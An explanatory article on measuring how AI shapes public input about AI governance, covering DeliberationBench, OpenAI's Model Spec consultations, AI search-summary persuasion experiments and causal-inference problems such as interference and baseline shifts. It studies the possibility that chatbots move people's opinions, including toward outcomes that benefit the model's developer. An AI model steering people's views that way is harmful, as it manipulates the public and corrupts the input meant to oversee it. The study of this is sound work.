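# Population-wide AI influence that randomized public-input experiments cannot detect

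## Public-input experiments and the purpose of their control groups

In a public-input process, such as a survey, consultation, deliberative poll or citizens' assembly, a company or government asks members of the public how artificial intelligence (AI) should behave or how the law should govern it. Some questions are broad, such as whether a chatbot should ever seem human, and others are narrow, such as whether it may draw on a person's past conversations without telling them. Because many participants also use AI systems, researchers have begun to test whether those systems influence the answers. They usually run a randomized experiment, in which they give an AI tool to a randomly chosen group of participants but not to a control group, then compare the two groups' answers. This comparison can detect influence that acts on only one group, but not influence that reached both groups beforehand,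 for example through years of chatbot use or through news that journalists wrote with AI.

The formats differ mostly in how much thinking people do before they answer. Survey respondents answer on the spot, and anyone who wants to can comment in a consultation. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, organisers first poll a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing material. The participants discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and then the organisers poll them again. Members of a citizens' assembly usually meet over several sessions and write recommendations. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, report that a typical assembly has 50 to 200 people and that the cost of facilitators, venues and pay keeps even well-funded deliberative polls to a few hundred.

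Collective Constitutional AI is an early example from an AI company. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them through the online platform Polis. Anthropic turned the widely supported rules into a "constitution", a written list of principles for training. It trained one model on this constitution and another on the constitution its own staff had written.

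OpenAI asks for public input on its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave. The latest request was an open call on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values and, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), invited comment on those values and the trade-offs between them. For an earlier, structured study, *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries and showed each person 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, chosen because reasonable people might disagree about the right response. Participants ranked four model-written answers to each request. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers by the Spec, and people agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content,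 and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes suggested by participants' responses and put off or rejected others.

In a follow-up in *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) brought back 685 of those participants and added 297 new ones from 31 countries to test whether the criteria the first participants had written would predict rankings of new answers. Both returning and new participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60% of paired comparisons.

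### Why a developer needs to know what shaped the answers

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company trains its models toward the Spec and that public feedback has led to many changes in the Spec since the first version. This creates a feedback loop. People talk to a model trained toward the Spec, some of them later tell OpenAI how a model should behave, and OpenAI revises the Spec and trains the next model toward the revision. If the conversations have already nudged people toward the model's default behavior, a developer that trains on their answers is partly following preferences that its own model helped shape.

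The 80% agreement may exist because most people hold, for their own reasons, roughly the values that OpenAI wrote down, or partly because some of them learned from ChatGPT what a good chatbot answer looks like. The survey cannot separate these explanations, because OpenAI did not decide who had used chatbots. Comparing heavy users with light users would not settle it either, since people who take up AI already differ from people who avoid it. In an update on its grants for democratic inputs to AI, OpenAI reported that some teams found participants recruited online to be more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism went with more support for how AI models behave. That pattern could arise even if no chatbot had changed anyone's mind.

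A developer collecting public input needs to know how far its products moved respondents' answers, and in which direction. It does not need respondents whom AI has never influenced, who would be hard to find by now. Everyone's opinions are shaped by outside influences, and AI's influence can be useful. A person who has used chatbots for two years probably knows better what to ask of them than a person who never has. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) similarly argues that if a model explains the details of a complex policy and the user changes their mind as a result, the influence may have done the user good. But a developer has a stake in the answers and also controls one of the things that shape them. Newspapers and schools shape opinions too, but they do not usually collect public opinion about themselves to decide what to print or teach next. *DeliberationBench*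 singles out as especially worrying the case where a model moves people in a direction that materially benefits the company that made it.

### The two-arm test

The standard way to find out runs as follows.

1. Researchers recruit participants, often from an online panel of people who take surveys for pay.
2. They survey everyone on the questions at issue.
3. They assign each participant at random to one of two groups. The treatment arm gets access to an AI tool during the process, and the control arm gets none.
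4. They survey everyone again with the same questions.
5. They compare the average answer, or the average change in answer, between the arms.

The idea of a potential outcome helps to explain why the random draw in step 3 is the most important part of the experiment. A potential outcome is the answer a person would give under a stated condition, whether or not that condition occurs. Suppose a participant called Ana would place herself at 4 after a session without AI and at 6 after a session with it, on a scale from 0 (chatbots should never seem human) to 10 (they should seem as human as possible). Those are her two potential outcomes, and the effect of the tool on her is the difference of 2 points. Nobody can observe that difference, because Ana goes through only one of the sessions.

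If researchers draw both arms at random from a large enough pool, the arms will contain about the same mix of ages, party loyalties, temperaments and habits, including habits with AI. The control arm's average answer then estimates what the treatment arm's average would have been without the tool. If the control arm averages 4.6 and the treatment arm 5.1, the tool raised the average by about half a point, give or take chance differences between the arms.

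These experiments rely on the no-interference assumption that one person's outcome does not depend on the treatment other people receive. Suppose Ana is in the control arm, but the man next to her in the discussion group has a chatbot and repeats its best argument to her. Her answer is no longer what she would have said had nobody used AI. Worse, what she would say without a chatbot of her own no longer has a single value, because it depends on who around her has one.

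Careful researchers keep participants who receive the AI treatment from influencing the control group during the study. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 1,173 Americans read a short primer on one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition, and then discuss it in groups of three. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that questioned them about their reasoning, others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Li and colleagues put only participants from the same condition in each group, so those who had used the chatbot never discussed the policy with those who had not, and used the group as the unit of analysis.

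The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. Discussions were better after the chatbot session than after the video, by 0.31 standard deviations on an index of discussion quality. But the video group had not been prompted to reflect, so that gap combines the benefit of the chatbot with the benefit of reflecting. The comparison with unassisted writing isolates the chatbot's contribution better, and there the gap was 0.27. The researchers also surveyed people's stance on the policy three times. People who had used the chatbot changed their minds after reflecting, and the others changed theirs after the group discussion. A single survey at the end would not have shown this difference.

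### DeliberationBench

DeliberationBench is the closest thing so far to a full-scale test of whether chatbots change people's opinions on how chatbots should behave. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals on twelve topics from four American deliberative polls, held between 2019 and 2023, whose organisers had recorded opinions before and after deliberation. Six topics came from a forum on AI chatbots that Meta held in 2023. They concern how chatbots should treat people, including how human they may seem, what sources they should cite and how far they may personalize their answers. The other six concern American politics, including voting rules, energy, taxes and benefits.

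They then recruited 4,088 US participants through Prolific, an online panel. Participants reported their prior use of AI, their trust in chatbots and their politics, and rated the proposals within one topic from 0 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six models widely used by the public in 2025, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Three quarters of participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest chatted with it about travel.

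Participants in this study's control arm also talked with a chatbot. This was sensible because half the topics were about chatbots, and using one for a few minutes might change a person's mind about them. Since both arms talked with a model, any difference between them should come from discussing the topic. Hewitt and colleagues explain that the control model was instructed to stick to travel in case participants who had just answered policy questions steered the chat back to policy. The study therefore cannot measure how contact with a chatbot in itself affects opinions about chatbots, because the design deliberately subtracts that effect.

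Participants in the treatment arm talked with the model for ten minutes on average, and about 44% said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views. Between the two surveys, individual answers moved up or down by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots. The larger movement on chatbots does not show that AI is especially good at changing minds about AI, because people's answers vary somewhat between surveys even without a conversation, and may vary more on a newer subject.

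Hewitt and colleagues took deliberation as a benchmark of legitimate influence, and their main analysis tested whether the models moved average opinion on each proposal in the same direction as the deliberative polls had. On the whole they did, both on the political questions (p = 0.02) and on those about chatbots (p = 0.01). The researchers found no such association in the control arm (p = 0.46 and 0.26), and they attribute the shifts to discussion of the issues. They are probably right, but the contrast is weaker than it looks because the control arm had only about 1,000 people, or some 85 per topic. Its averages are therefore noisier, and an association of the same size would be harder to detect there.

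A result on polarization shows the purpose of the control arm more clearly. In the original polls, deliberation had brought opinions closer together. After the chatbot conversations, the standard deviation of opinion was slightly higher than before, by about 0.1 (p < 0.01). The difference from the travel-chat arm fell short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07), so part of the widening may have come from being surveyed twice or from something else that happened to everyone. Without a control arm, one would report that chatbots polarize people. The gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed (+0.03, p = 0.71), whereas deliberation had narrowed it by 0.31.

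The six models had very similar effects. They differed significantly on only one topic, and that difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a model's particular character may matter less to its influence than one might have suspected. If so, comparing one company's model with another's is a poor way to look for influence, because the comparison would miss any influence that all the models share.

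Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their benchmark. Deliberative polls have biases of their own, because experts choose what goes into the briefing material. The idea that deliberation is the right standard comes from Western liberal democracy, and every participant lived in the United States. The polls also go out of date. The study left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, and Hewitt and colleagues expect the same problem with fast-moving subjects such as AI. A model might also sometimes inform people better than a deliberative poll would, in which case departing from the benchmark would not be a flaw.

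### AI inside the deliberation itself

Participants in DeliberationBench never met one another. Two European projects in 2026 used AI in group deliberation, which is closer to how an assembly would use it.

*How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a randomized experiment run in Finland in spring 2026, in which about 400 university students deliberated on the use of AI in higher education. The researchers separately varied whether participants used AI while learning about the topic and whether AI helped to integrate their different viewpoints, which made four groups, including one with no AI at either stage. Surveys before and after measured knowledge, attitudes and trust. The published abstract gives no results.

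*Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes a chatbot that political scientists and computer scientists at the University of Wuppertal in Germany built for a citizens' assembly on how a mid-sized town could encourage democratic participation. The team filled its database with what the invited experts had told the assembly, and any member could ask it questions at any time. The evaluation combined observation, interviews and three rounds of surveys, but this abstract also reports no findings. It describes no randomized group without the chatbot. Without such a group, it would be hard to tell whether the chatbot, the experts or the other members had caused any change in members' views between surveys.

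The Wuppertal case illustrates the usual argument for a control arm. Subtracting one arm's average from the other's removes any influence that acted equally on both. In DeliberationBench, this usefully removes the effects of answering the same questions twice and of spending a few minutes with a chatbot. But it also removes every other influence the arms share equally, including ones the researchers never thought of and ones a developer would want to know about.

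## What a randomized comparison measures when everyone already lives with AI

Y(z, s) is a participant's answer, where z is the participant's own access to the AI tool during the process (1 in the treatment arm, 0 in the control arm) and s is saturation, meaning how far AI use and AI-made content have spread through the population and its information sources. Y(0, s) is the answer a person would give without the tool in the world as it is. Y(0, 0) is the answer the same person would give without the tool in a world where AI had never come into general use. Both are potential outcomes, but nobody can observe the second.

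The value of z depends only on the researchers' random assignment. A control participant who asks a chatbot for advice every evening still has z = 0. Her habit counts towards s because she would have had it in either arm.

A developer that wants to know how far AI has moved the public's answers is asking for Y(1, s) − Y(0, 0). Adding and subtracting Y(0, s) splits that difference into two parts:

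Y(1, s) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)] + [Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0)]

The first bracket is the access effect, the difference AI access makes to one participant while the rest of the world stays the same. The second is the baseline shift, the change saturation makes in people's answers whether or not they get access. Together they are the population-wide effect, the difference between a world with AI in general use and the same world without it.

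A randomized experiment estimates only the first bracket. The control arm's average estimates the average of Y(0, s), which includes the baseline shift. The treatment arm's average estimates the average of Y(1, s), which includes the baseline shift plus the access effect. Subtracting the control average from the treatment average cancels the baseline shift, even if the shift differs from person to person. Saturation may have changed a student's opinions a great deal and a retired farmer's hardly at all, but random assignment puts similar numbers of students and farmers in each arm, so the average shift is about the same in both.

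Y(0, 0) describes a hypothetical version of today's world without AI, not the past. A 2019 opinion poll predates the spread of chatbots, but also a pandemic and a surge in prices. For a question about taxes or energy, today's world without AI is hard to picture but makes sense. For a question like whether a chatbot may draw on a person's past conversations, it is a poor reference point, because people in a world without chatbots would have little reason to hold a view. An earlier, lower level of saturation works better for such questions, and the equation still holds with that level in place of zero.

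### A worked example

Suppose a government consults the public on a law that would require companies to let any customer speak to a human being. People could have an opinion about this even without AI, since recorded phone menus annoyed customers long before chatbots existed. In a world without AI, 40% would support the law. With AI everywhere, as it is now, 52% of the control arm support it, compared with 54% of the treatment arm, whose members could consult a chatbot before answering.

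The trial measures an access effect of 2 percentage points. The baseline shift is 12 points, so the population-wide effect is 14 points, seven times the access effect.

The 12 points need not come from persuasion. People may have changed their minds because a customer-service bot failed to help them, because a chatbot once explained the arguments to them, or because they read an article that a journalist drafted with AI. The definition counts all of these changes, since none would have happened without AI. Whether a developer should worry about a given part of the shift is a separate question. For example, a person who wants to reach a human because bots keep failing her has learned from experience.

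Researchers could correctly report that access to a chatbot during the consultation changed support by 2 points. It would be a mistake to shorten this to "AI barely affects what people think about this law", which is a claim about the population-wide effect that the researchers did not measure.

### Why more participants would not help

A larger trial would make the 2-point estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 14, because the trial does not estimate the other 12 points. With 1,000 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval around the 2-point difference runs from about −2.4 to +6.4 points, so the researchers could not rule out that the tool had no effect. With 10,000 in each arm it runs from 0.6 to 3.4, and with a million from about 1.9 to 2.1.

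The problem lies in the trial's design, as two hypothetical worlds illustrate. In world A, AI raised support from 40% to 52%, as above. In world B, support also rose from 40% to 52%, but it would have done so without AI, for example because an airline strike left thousands of passengers stuck in phone queues and angered the public. Researchers who run the trial in either world find 52% support in the control arm and 54% in the treatment arm.

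| | Support today if AI had never spread | Control arm | Treatment arm | Access effect | Baseline shift | Population-wide effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A: AI raised support | 40% | 52% | 54% | +2 | +12 | +14 |
| World B: other events raised support | 52% | 52% | 54% | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| World C: AI lowered support | 60% | 52% | 54% | +2 | −8 | −6 |

Any given result is equally likely in both worlds, so the results are not evidence for one over the other. Someone who thought A and B equally likely before the trial should still think so afterwards, however many people took part. An older poll that recorded 40% would not distinguish them either, because support rose over time in both worlds.

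In world C, the baseline shift runs opposite to the access effect. Suppose that without AI, support for the law would have reached 60% because companies would have kept their infuriating phone menus. Good chatbots then convinced many customers that they could do without a human. A session with the tool still raises support a little, because the chatbot explains what the law would do. In the trial, AI raises support by 2 points, even though it has lowered support among the public as a whole. A government that used only the control arm's answers to correct for AI's influence would estimate support without AI at 52%, which is 8 points too low.

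Without further assumptions, the trial limits the population-wide effect only because support without AI must lie between 0% and 100%. If 54% of the treatment arm support the law, the effect on them is between −46 and +54 points.

Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin (2026) describe the general obstacle in *Average versus expected causal effects under interference*. They imagine a table with one row for each participant and one column for every possible way of assigning the treatment. Each cell holds the answer that participant would give under that assignment. With three participants, the table has eight columns; with 1,000, the number of columns is 302 digits long. A study of any size reveals only one column. That column carries no information about the others unless the researcher assumes something that connects them, for example that a person's answer depends only on how many of their friends received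 the treatment.

None of these columns shows the world without AI. The researchers randomly choose which participants get the tool, but every possible assignment takes place in today's world. If saturation made no difference to anyone's answer, Y(0, s) would equal Y(0, 0), the baseline shift would be zero, and the 2 points would be the whole effect. Anyone who reads the trial's result as a measure of AI's total influence is making this assumption, usually without saying so.

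### Local and global interventions

Researchers who study social media ran into the same problem, and Felton (2026) defines the two quantities precisely in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*. He discusses the claim that the mass adoption of social media did much to worsen American teenagers' mental health from about 2012. Critics of this claim cite randomized trials in which people gave up social media, often for one to three weeks, and felt only slightly better. Felton does not fully endorse the claim, but he argues that the trials provide little evidence against it because each participant quit while most people around them kept using social media.

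Felton illustrates this with two imaginary trials in a set of high schools. In one, researchers pick a single social media user from each school and randomly assign that student to quit or continue. In the other, they randomly assign whole schools, so that every student at a treated school quits at the same time. If a student called Alice quits alone, her friends still show her posts on their phones and socialize online without her. If her whole school quits, both stop. He compares quitting alone to giving up cigarettes in a cramped, badly ventilated apartment building full of heavy smokers, where a person's lungs would benefit much more if the entire building quit.

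For each person in the population, he defines two effects:

- The local-intervention effect is the person's outcome if they quit and nobody else does, minus their outcome if nobody quits.
- The global-intervention effect is the person's outcome if everybody quits, minus their outcome if nobody quits.

He then averages each of them over the whole population. Both definitions start from the current world, in which nobody has quit. An experiment that gives some participants access to AI also leaves everyone else's habits unchanged, so it is a local intervention and estimates a local effect. The population-wide effect corresponds to Felton's global effect with the sign reversed, because he considers removing a technology rather than adding one. The match is not exact, because quitting after years of use may not undo the effects of joining. Felton mentions widespread access to generative AI as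 another global intervention that researchers could study by randomizing whole groups.

He also distinguishes two versions of the no-interference assumption. Under sample non-interference, a participant's outcome does not depend on the treatment other participants receive. Under population non-interference, it does not depend on the treatment of anyone else, inside or outside the trial. Suppose Alice and Bill attend the same school, and researchers recruit one student from each school, including Alice but not Bill. No participant affects any other, so sample non-interference holds. Bill's social media use can still affect Alice, so population non-interference fails.

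The studies of AI and public opinion mostly fit this pattern. In DeliberationBench, members of an online panel each talked alone with a chatbot. Probably few of them knew each other or discussed the study, so sample non-interference probably holds. In Li and colleagues' study it probably fails for individuals, because members of a discussion group could sway one another. But Li and colleagues compared whole groups, so they need only assume that one group did not affect another. Neither design can ensure population non-interference, and no precaution within a study could, because the influence comes from people and publications that the researchers do not control. A reviewer who confirms that participants in the two arms could not have influenced each other therefore still learns nothing about the baseline shift.

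Interference, in which one participant's treatment affects another's outcome, is in some ways the lesser problem. *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens, 2017) studies experiments in which researchers wrongly assume there is none. It defines an estimand (the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate) that still makes sense in this case. This is the change in a participant's outcome when only their own treatment changes and everyone else's is held fixed, averaged over all participants and all the ways the random assignment could have turned out. If each participant affects only a limited number of others, the ordinary difference between the two arms gets close to this quantity in a large sample, although the usual confidence intervals may be misleading. The paper distinguishes this quantity from the "all-or-nothing" effect of treating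 everyone compared with treating no one, and notes that under the same conditions no estimator is sure to approach the all-or-nothing effect as the sample grows.

The trial on the customer-service law can therefore be run correctly and still mislead. Bias is the gap between what a study estimates on average and the quantity someone wants to know. The 2 points are an unbiased estimate of the access effect, but the developer asked about the population-wide effect. As an estimate of that, they have a bias of −12 points, which is the baseline shift with its sign reversed.

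### Smoking and vaccines

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described this problem in 1985. If everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, he argued, studies comparing lung cancer patients with healthy people would find differences in inherited susceptibility but not in smoking, and researchers would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. He also gave a real example, drinking water. Softer water was linked to higher death rates from heart disease across the United Kingdom, where water hardness varies widely, but not within Scotland, where all the water is soft. Rose concluded that the causes of individual cases can differ from the causes of a population's rate of disease, and that the latter show up only in comparisons between populations or over time.

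Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease*, a commentary on Rose's paper, shows that even when exposure varies, a factor can explain little of the difference between individuals but most of a population's cases. In a long-running study of British civil servants, age, smoking and employment grade together explained only 7% of the individual variation in deaths from lung cancer, because most smokers do not die of it. Yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers. Similarly, AI access might explain very little of why one participant supports the customer-service law and another opposes it, while AI explains most of why 52% of the public support it when 40% otherwise would.

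A randomized experiment does not escape Rose's problem, because the difference in exposure that researchers create is small and comes on top of a large exposure that everyone shares. If researchers in Rose's imaginary country gave a random half of the population a twenty-first cigarette each day and compared the two halves, they would learn only what one more cigarette does to people who already smoke twenty.

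Vaccine researchers have the most developed vocabulary for these effects, because a person's risk of infection plainly depends on what happens to other people. Halloran (2024), in *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, traces the idea to Ronald Ross, who in 1916 used the term "dependent happenings" for events whose frequency depends on how many people they have already affected. Infections are dependent happenings, and opinions probably are too. Hudgens and Halloran (2008) expressed the types of effect in terms of potential outcomes, for studies that first assign groups to different levels of treatment and then assign individuals within them. Halloran explains the basic comparisons using population A, where a vaccination programme has reached some people, and population B, where nobody is vaccinated. The table below applies these comparisons to the example of the law, with A as a population that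 lives with AI and B as one without it.

| Effect | Comparison | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | People with access in A against people without access in A | 2 points |
| Indirect | People without access in A against people in B | 12 points |
| Total | People with access in A against people in B | 14 points |
| Overall | Everyone in A against everyone in B | 12 to 14 points, depending on how many in A have access |

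The direct effect is the access effect, the indirect effect is the baseline shift, and the total effect is the population-wide effect. The overall effect averages over everyone in population A, including people without the tool. If half have it, average support is 53%, and the overall effect is 13 points. A trial inside population A can measure only the direct effect. Measuring the other three requires a population B, and Halloran recommends using several populations because communities differ for reasons unrelated to the vaccine.

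Widespread treatment can also change the result of a vaccine trial. In the main trial of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, Halloran reports, 8 vaccinated participants and 162 participants who received a placebo fell ill, over about 2,200 person-years of observation in each group. That is roughly 4 cases per 1,000 person-years in the vaccinated group and 73 in the placebo group. The placebo group's rate depends on how many infected people its members meet. If researchers had run the same trial in a country where vaccination had already cut infections to a tenth, the placebo group's rate would have been about 7 and the vaccinated group's well under 1. The difference between the groups would have shrunk from 69 cases to about 7 because the vaccine had already protected the whole population so well. Vaccine researchers avoid some of this confusion by reporting the percentage reduction in cases, which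 would still be 95%, but studies of opinion usually report a difference.

Something similar could happen with AI. Karwa and colleagues split each person's potential outcome into the effect of their own treatment, the effect of exposure to other people's treatment, and an interaction between the two. Suppose that in a world without AI, giving one person the chatbot would have raised their probability of supporting the law from 40% to 50%. Today the same chatbot raises it only from 52% to 54%, because many people have already come across its arguments. The total rise from 40% to 54% is 14 points, made up of 10 for the person's own access, 12 for living in a world where AI is widespread, and −8 for the interaction. The trial measures only the sum of the first and last, which is 2 points.

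Even if ten minutes with a capable chatbot barely change anyone's mind, scattered, second-hand exposure to AI may have changed opinions substantially. Inferring otherwise would be reasonable if the access effect did not depend on saturation. But the effect might be small because earlier exposure had already produced most of the change a chatbot could produce. Saturation could also increase the access effect, if people who are used to chatbots trust them more and are easier to persuade. A trial at a single level of saturation cannot show which of these is happening.

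### What the trial does answer

Suppose the organiser of a citizens' assembly has to decide whether members may use a chatbot during the sessions. She cannot change saturation, so members will bring whatever AI has already done to their opinions whether or not she allows the tool. If she allows it, she will get answers like Y(1, s), and if she forbids it, answers like Y(0, s). A randomized trial estimates the difference. The baseline shift is the same under both options, so it should drop out of her decision, as it does in the trial. Felton defends individually randomized social media trials on similar grounds, since they can inform a person who is thinking of quitting or a parent deciding whether a child may join.

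The trial therefore helps the organiser decide whether to allow this tool in this room now. If the tool raises support for the law by 2 points, she can judge whether that is an acceptable trade-off for better-informed discussion or a benefit in itself. The result may not apply to other tools. The Wuppertal assembly's chatbot, for example, drew on what the invited experts had said and might affect members quite differently from a general-purpose chatbot. The result may also not last, since both the tools and saturation keep changing.

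The result also depends on how many people in the room have the tool. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis (2015)* points out that when people influence one another, the effects a study defines apply only to its participants and depend on the probabilities with which researchers assigned the treatment. If half of each discussion group had the chatbot, the members without it probably heard some of its arguments from the others, and the measured difference would be smaller than the difference between a group where everyone had it and a group where no one did. Sävje and colleagues show that, when interference is limited, a result still gives some guidance for experiments with a similar design. From a trial in which half the members had the tool, the organiser could learn something about a room where 60% have it, but less about a room where everyone does. If she plans to give it to everyone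 or no one, she should randomize whole groups, as Li and colleagues did.

A developer that wants to extend the tool to the whole country faces a different decision, because its choice would change saturation. Hu, Li and Wager (2021), in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, consider trials in which an independent coin flip decides each person's treatment. They prove that the effect of slightly raising everyone's probability of treatment is the sum of the average effect of a person's treatment on that person and its average effect on everyone else. The access effect covers only the first, so even for a small expansion the developer would need to know how much people influence one another.

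Even that sum would describe only the effect of a small change from the present. If most of the 12-point shift happened early, when AI was new, another small change today might have almost no effect, and the developer could not use that result to calculate that 40% would have supported the law without AI.

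## How AI reaches participants assigned to do without it

A participant in the control arm goes without one AI tool during the session, which may be a ten-minute online survey or a few weekends of a citizens' assembly. She may have used chatbots for years, and outside the session she probably sees AI summaries when she searches the web. She also talks with people who use AI at home and at work. Any of these can change her answers.

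### Chatbot use before the study and between sessions

The most detailed recent figures come from the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, in which 49% used AI chatbots, including 66% of those under 30 and 23% of those aged 65 and over. Pew also found that 24% of adults used one every day (*About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 2026).

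Many participants assigned to do without AI started using it years ago. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made up 18% of American adults in 2023, 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026. Among adults under 30, the share was already 33% in 2023. Pew changed the wording of the question in 2026, so the increase from 2025 to 2026 is less certain than the earlier ones. Worldwide, OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, roughly one person in seven.

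Someone who has chatted with a bot for ten minutes a day over two years has spent about 120 hours with it, while the average conversation in DeliberationBench lasted only ten minutes. Most of that time probably went on recipes, emails and homework, so it may have done little to change their views on energy or taxes. But nearly all of it is relevant to their views on how chatbots should behave, because they see how a chatbot does behave in every conversation.

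In a process that runs over several weeks, chatbot use continues between sessions. An assembly of 150 people that matched the American adult population would include about 74 chatbot users, 36 of them daily. Organisers can keep chatbots out of the room, but they can't easily stop members from asking one at home what a briefing paper means. They may not want to stop them, since members who read up between sessions come better prepared. Some members would also find AI hard to avoid. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work, and that 13% of all adults get news from them.

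### Search summaries

People also encounter AI without opening a chatbot. Search engines now often place an AI-written summary above the results, and 60% of the adults in Gottfried and colleagues' survey said they read these summaries. Another 10% were not sure whether they had read one. Since only 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults read AI summaries without using chatbots, which is more than a fifth of the people a researcher might otherwise count as non-users. The share is larger if some chatbot users skip the summaries.

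In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a summary can change opinions. They preregistered their main hypotheses, then showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results. Each page covered one of four disputed health topics: raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. It listed twelve results in random order, four stressing benefits, four stressing harms and four neutral.

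For about four fifths of participants, the page also included a 100-word summary that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written from the text of those results. The researchers told the model to stress only the benefits or only the harms, and placed the summary at the top or in the middle of the page. The other 396 participants saw the same kind of page without a summary. Everyone then answered questions on six-point scales.

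| Outcome | Summary of benefits, compared with none | Summary of harms, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | +0.38 points (d = 0.25) | −0.40 points (d = −0.27) |
| Intention to use it | +0.15 points (d = 0.09, not significant) | −0.35 points (d = −0.21) |
| Policy support | +0.06 points (d = 0.04, not significant) | −0.34 points (d = −0.23) |

Positive numbers mean movement towards the benefits side, and d is the difference in standard deviations. A quarter of a standard deviation is a modest shift, but it came from a single paragraph that added no information to the page. Participants who saw a summary spent about as long on the page as those who did not. The summary's position had a smaller effect than its presence. Placing a harms summary at the top moved attitudes by a further 0.17 standard deviations, while the same comparison for benefits (0.10)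 was not significant. Position made no detectable difference to intentions or policy support.

The row on policy support matters most for a public-input process, and only the harms summary had a clear effect there. The experiment made its summaries deliberately one-sided. Real summaries are often more balanced, so the average one may not have the effects measured here. Participants could not click on anything or choose their own search terms, and they answered straight after reading. The people in the no-summary group were already living with real AI summaries when they took part in April 2025, so the experiment measured the effect of one more summary on people who already see them.

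It also gives a reason to doubt people's own reports of their exposure. Only participants who said they had noticed and read the summary rated how useful it was. Judging by the number of ratings, about a quarter of the 1,608 people whose page carried a summary did not report reading it. Some of them probably skipped it. Others may have read it without realizing it was AI-generated, and a researcher using self-reports to select people with no AI contact would wrongly include them.

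### Family, friends and colleagues

A person who never uses AI can still hear its arguments from someone who does. If she regularly talks with five other adults, and each has the average American adult's 49% chance of using a chatbot, the chance that none of them uses one is about 3%. But friends tend to be alike, and for a 70-year-old woman whose five closest contacts are all over 65, the chance is about 27%. The people with the least second-hand exposure are therefore mostly old people who know other old people, and they don't represent the rest of the public.

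Even participants who did without AI would usually have heard about it. In February 2026, only 3% of American adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they had heard or read nothing at all about AI. Half of these 127 people (with a margin of error of 10 points) said they were not sure how AI would affect society, compared with 8% of those who had heard a lot. So a researcher who recruited a control arm of people who had heard nothing about AI would find that many had no opinion to report on how it should behave.

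### Using AI while the trial is running

These routes cause two problems, depending on when the AI reaches the participant. If control participants use AI on the topic during the trial, the two arms differ less in their exposure than the researchers intended. Economists call the resulting error substitution bias, because people who are denied a service find a substitute.

*The Sensitivity of Experimental Impact Estimates* (Heckman and Smith, 2000) examines a large American trial of job training under the Job Training Partnership Act. Researchers randomly assigned 20,601 people to a treatment group that could enter the programme or a control group that could not, but other organisations offered similar courses to the general public. Among young women whom staff had recommended for classroom training, 58.6% of the treatment group and 40.1% of the control group received some within 18 months.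 For young men, the figures were 55.1% and 34.5%. The trial was meant to compare people with training to people without it, but the share who had been trained was only about 20 percentage points higher in the treatment group.

The trial found that the programme as a whole lowered young men's earnings and had almost no effect on young women's. Congress cut the programme's youth funding from $540 million in 1994 to $110 million in 1995. *Substitution and Dropout Bias in Social Experiments* (Heckman, Hohmann and colleagues, 2000) argues that people commonly misread such results, because a programme's failure to do better than close substitutes is not evidence that the type of service is ineffective.

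Heckman and Smith describe three ways to deal with the problem:

- Researchers can keep the measured difference and reinterpret it as the effect of the extra training that the programme provided, beyond what people found for themselves.
- They can divide the measured difference by the gap in training between the groups.
- They can compare trained people with untrained people inside the treatment group, and try to adjust statistically for the other differences between them.

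Dividing by the gap raised the estimated effect of classroom training on young men's yearly earnings from $334 to $1,883. Counting hours of training instead of people trained gave a corrected figure of $693. All three estimates have such large standard errors that the true effect could be zero. Heckman and Smith conclude that this training probably raised earnings compared with no training, but probably not by enough to justify its cost.

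The same correction can be applied to a public-input process. Suppose 90% of the treatment arm consult the chatbot they are given, 40% of the control arm consult their own chatbot at home, and support for a law ends up 2 points higher in the treatment arm. The gap in exposure is 50 percentage points, so consulting a chatbot would move support by 2 / 0.5 = 4 points. This assumes that a chatbot affects everyone equally, or at least that people's decisions to consult one don't depend on how much it would affect them. Heckman and Smith call the equivalent assumption for training "very strong". It looks just as strong here, because a member who questions a chatbot about the law at home is probably more open to its answers than a member who doesn't.

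The uncorrected estimate of 2 points is still the right one for an organiser deciding whether to provide the tool, but a developer that wants to know how consulting AI affects opinion needs an estimate closer to 4 points.

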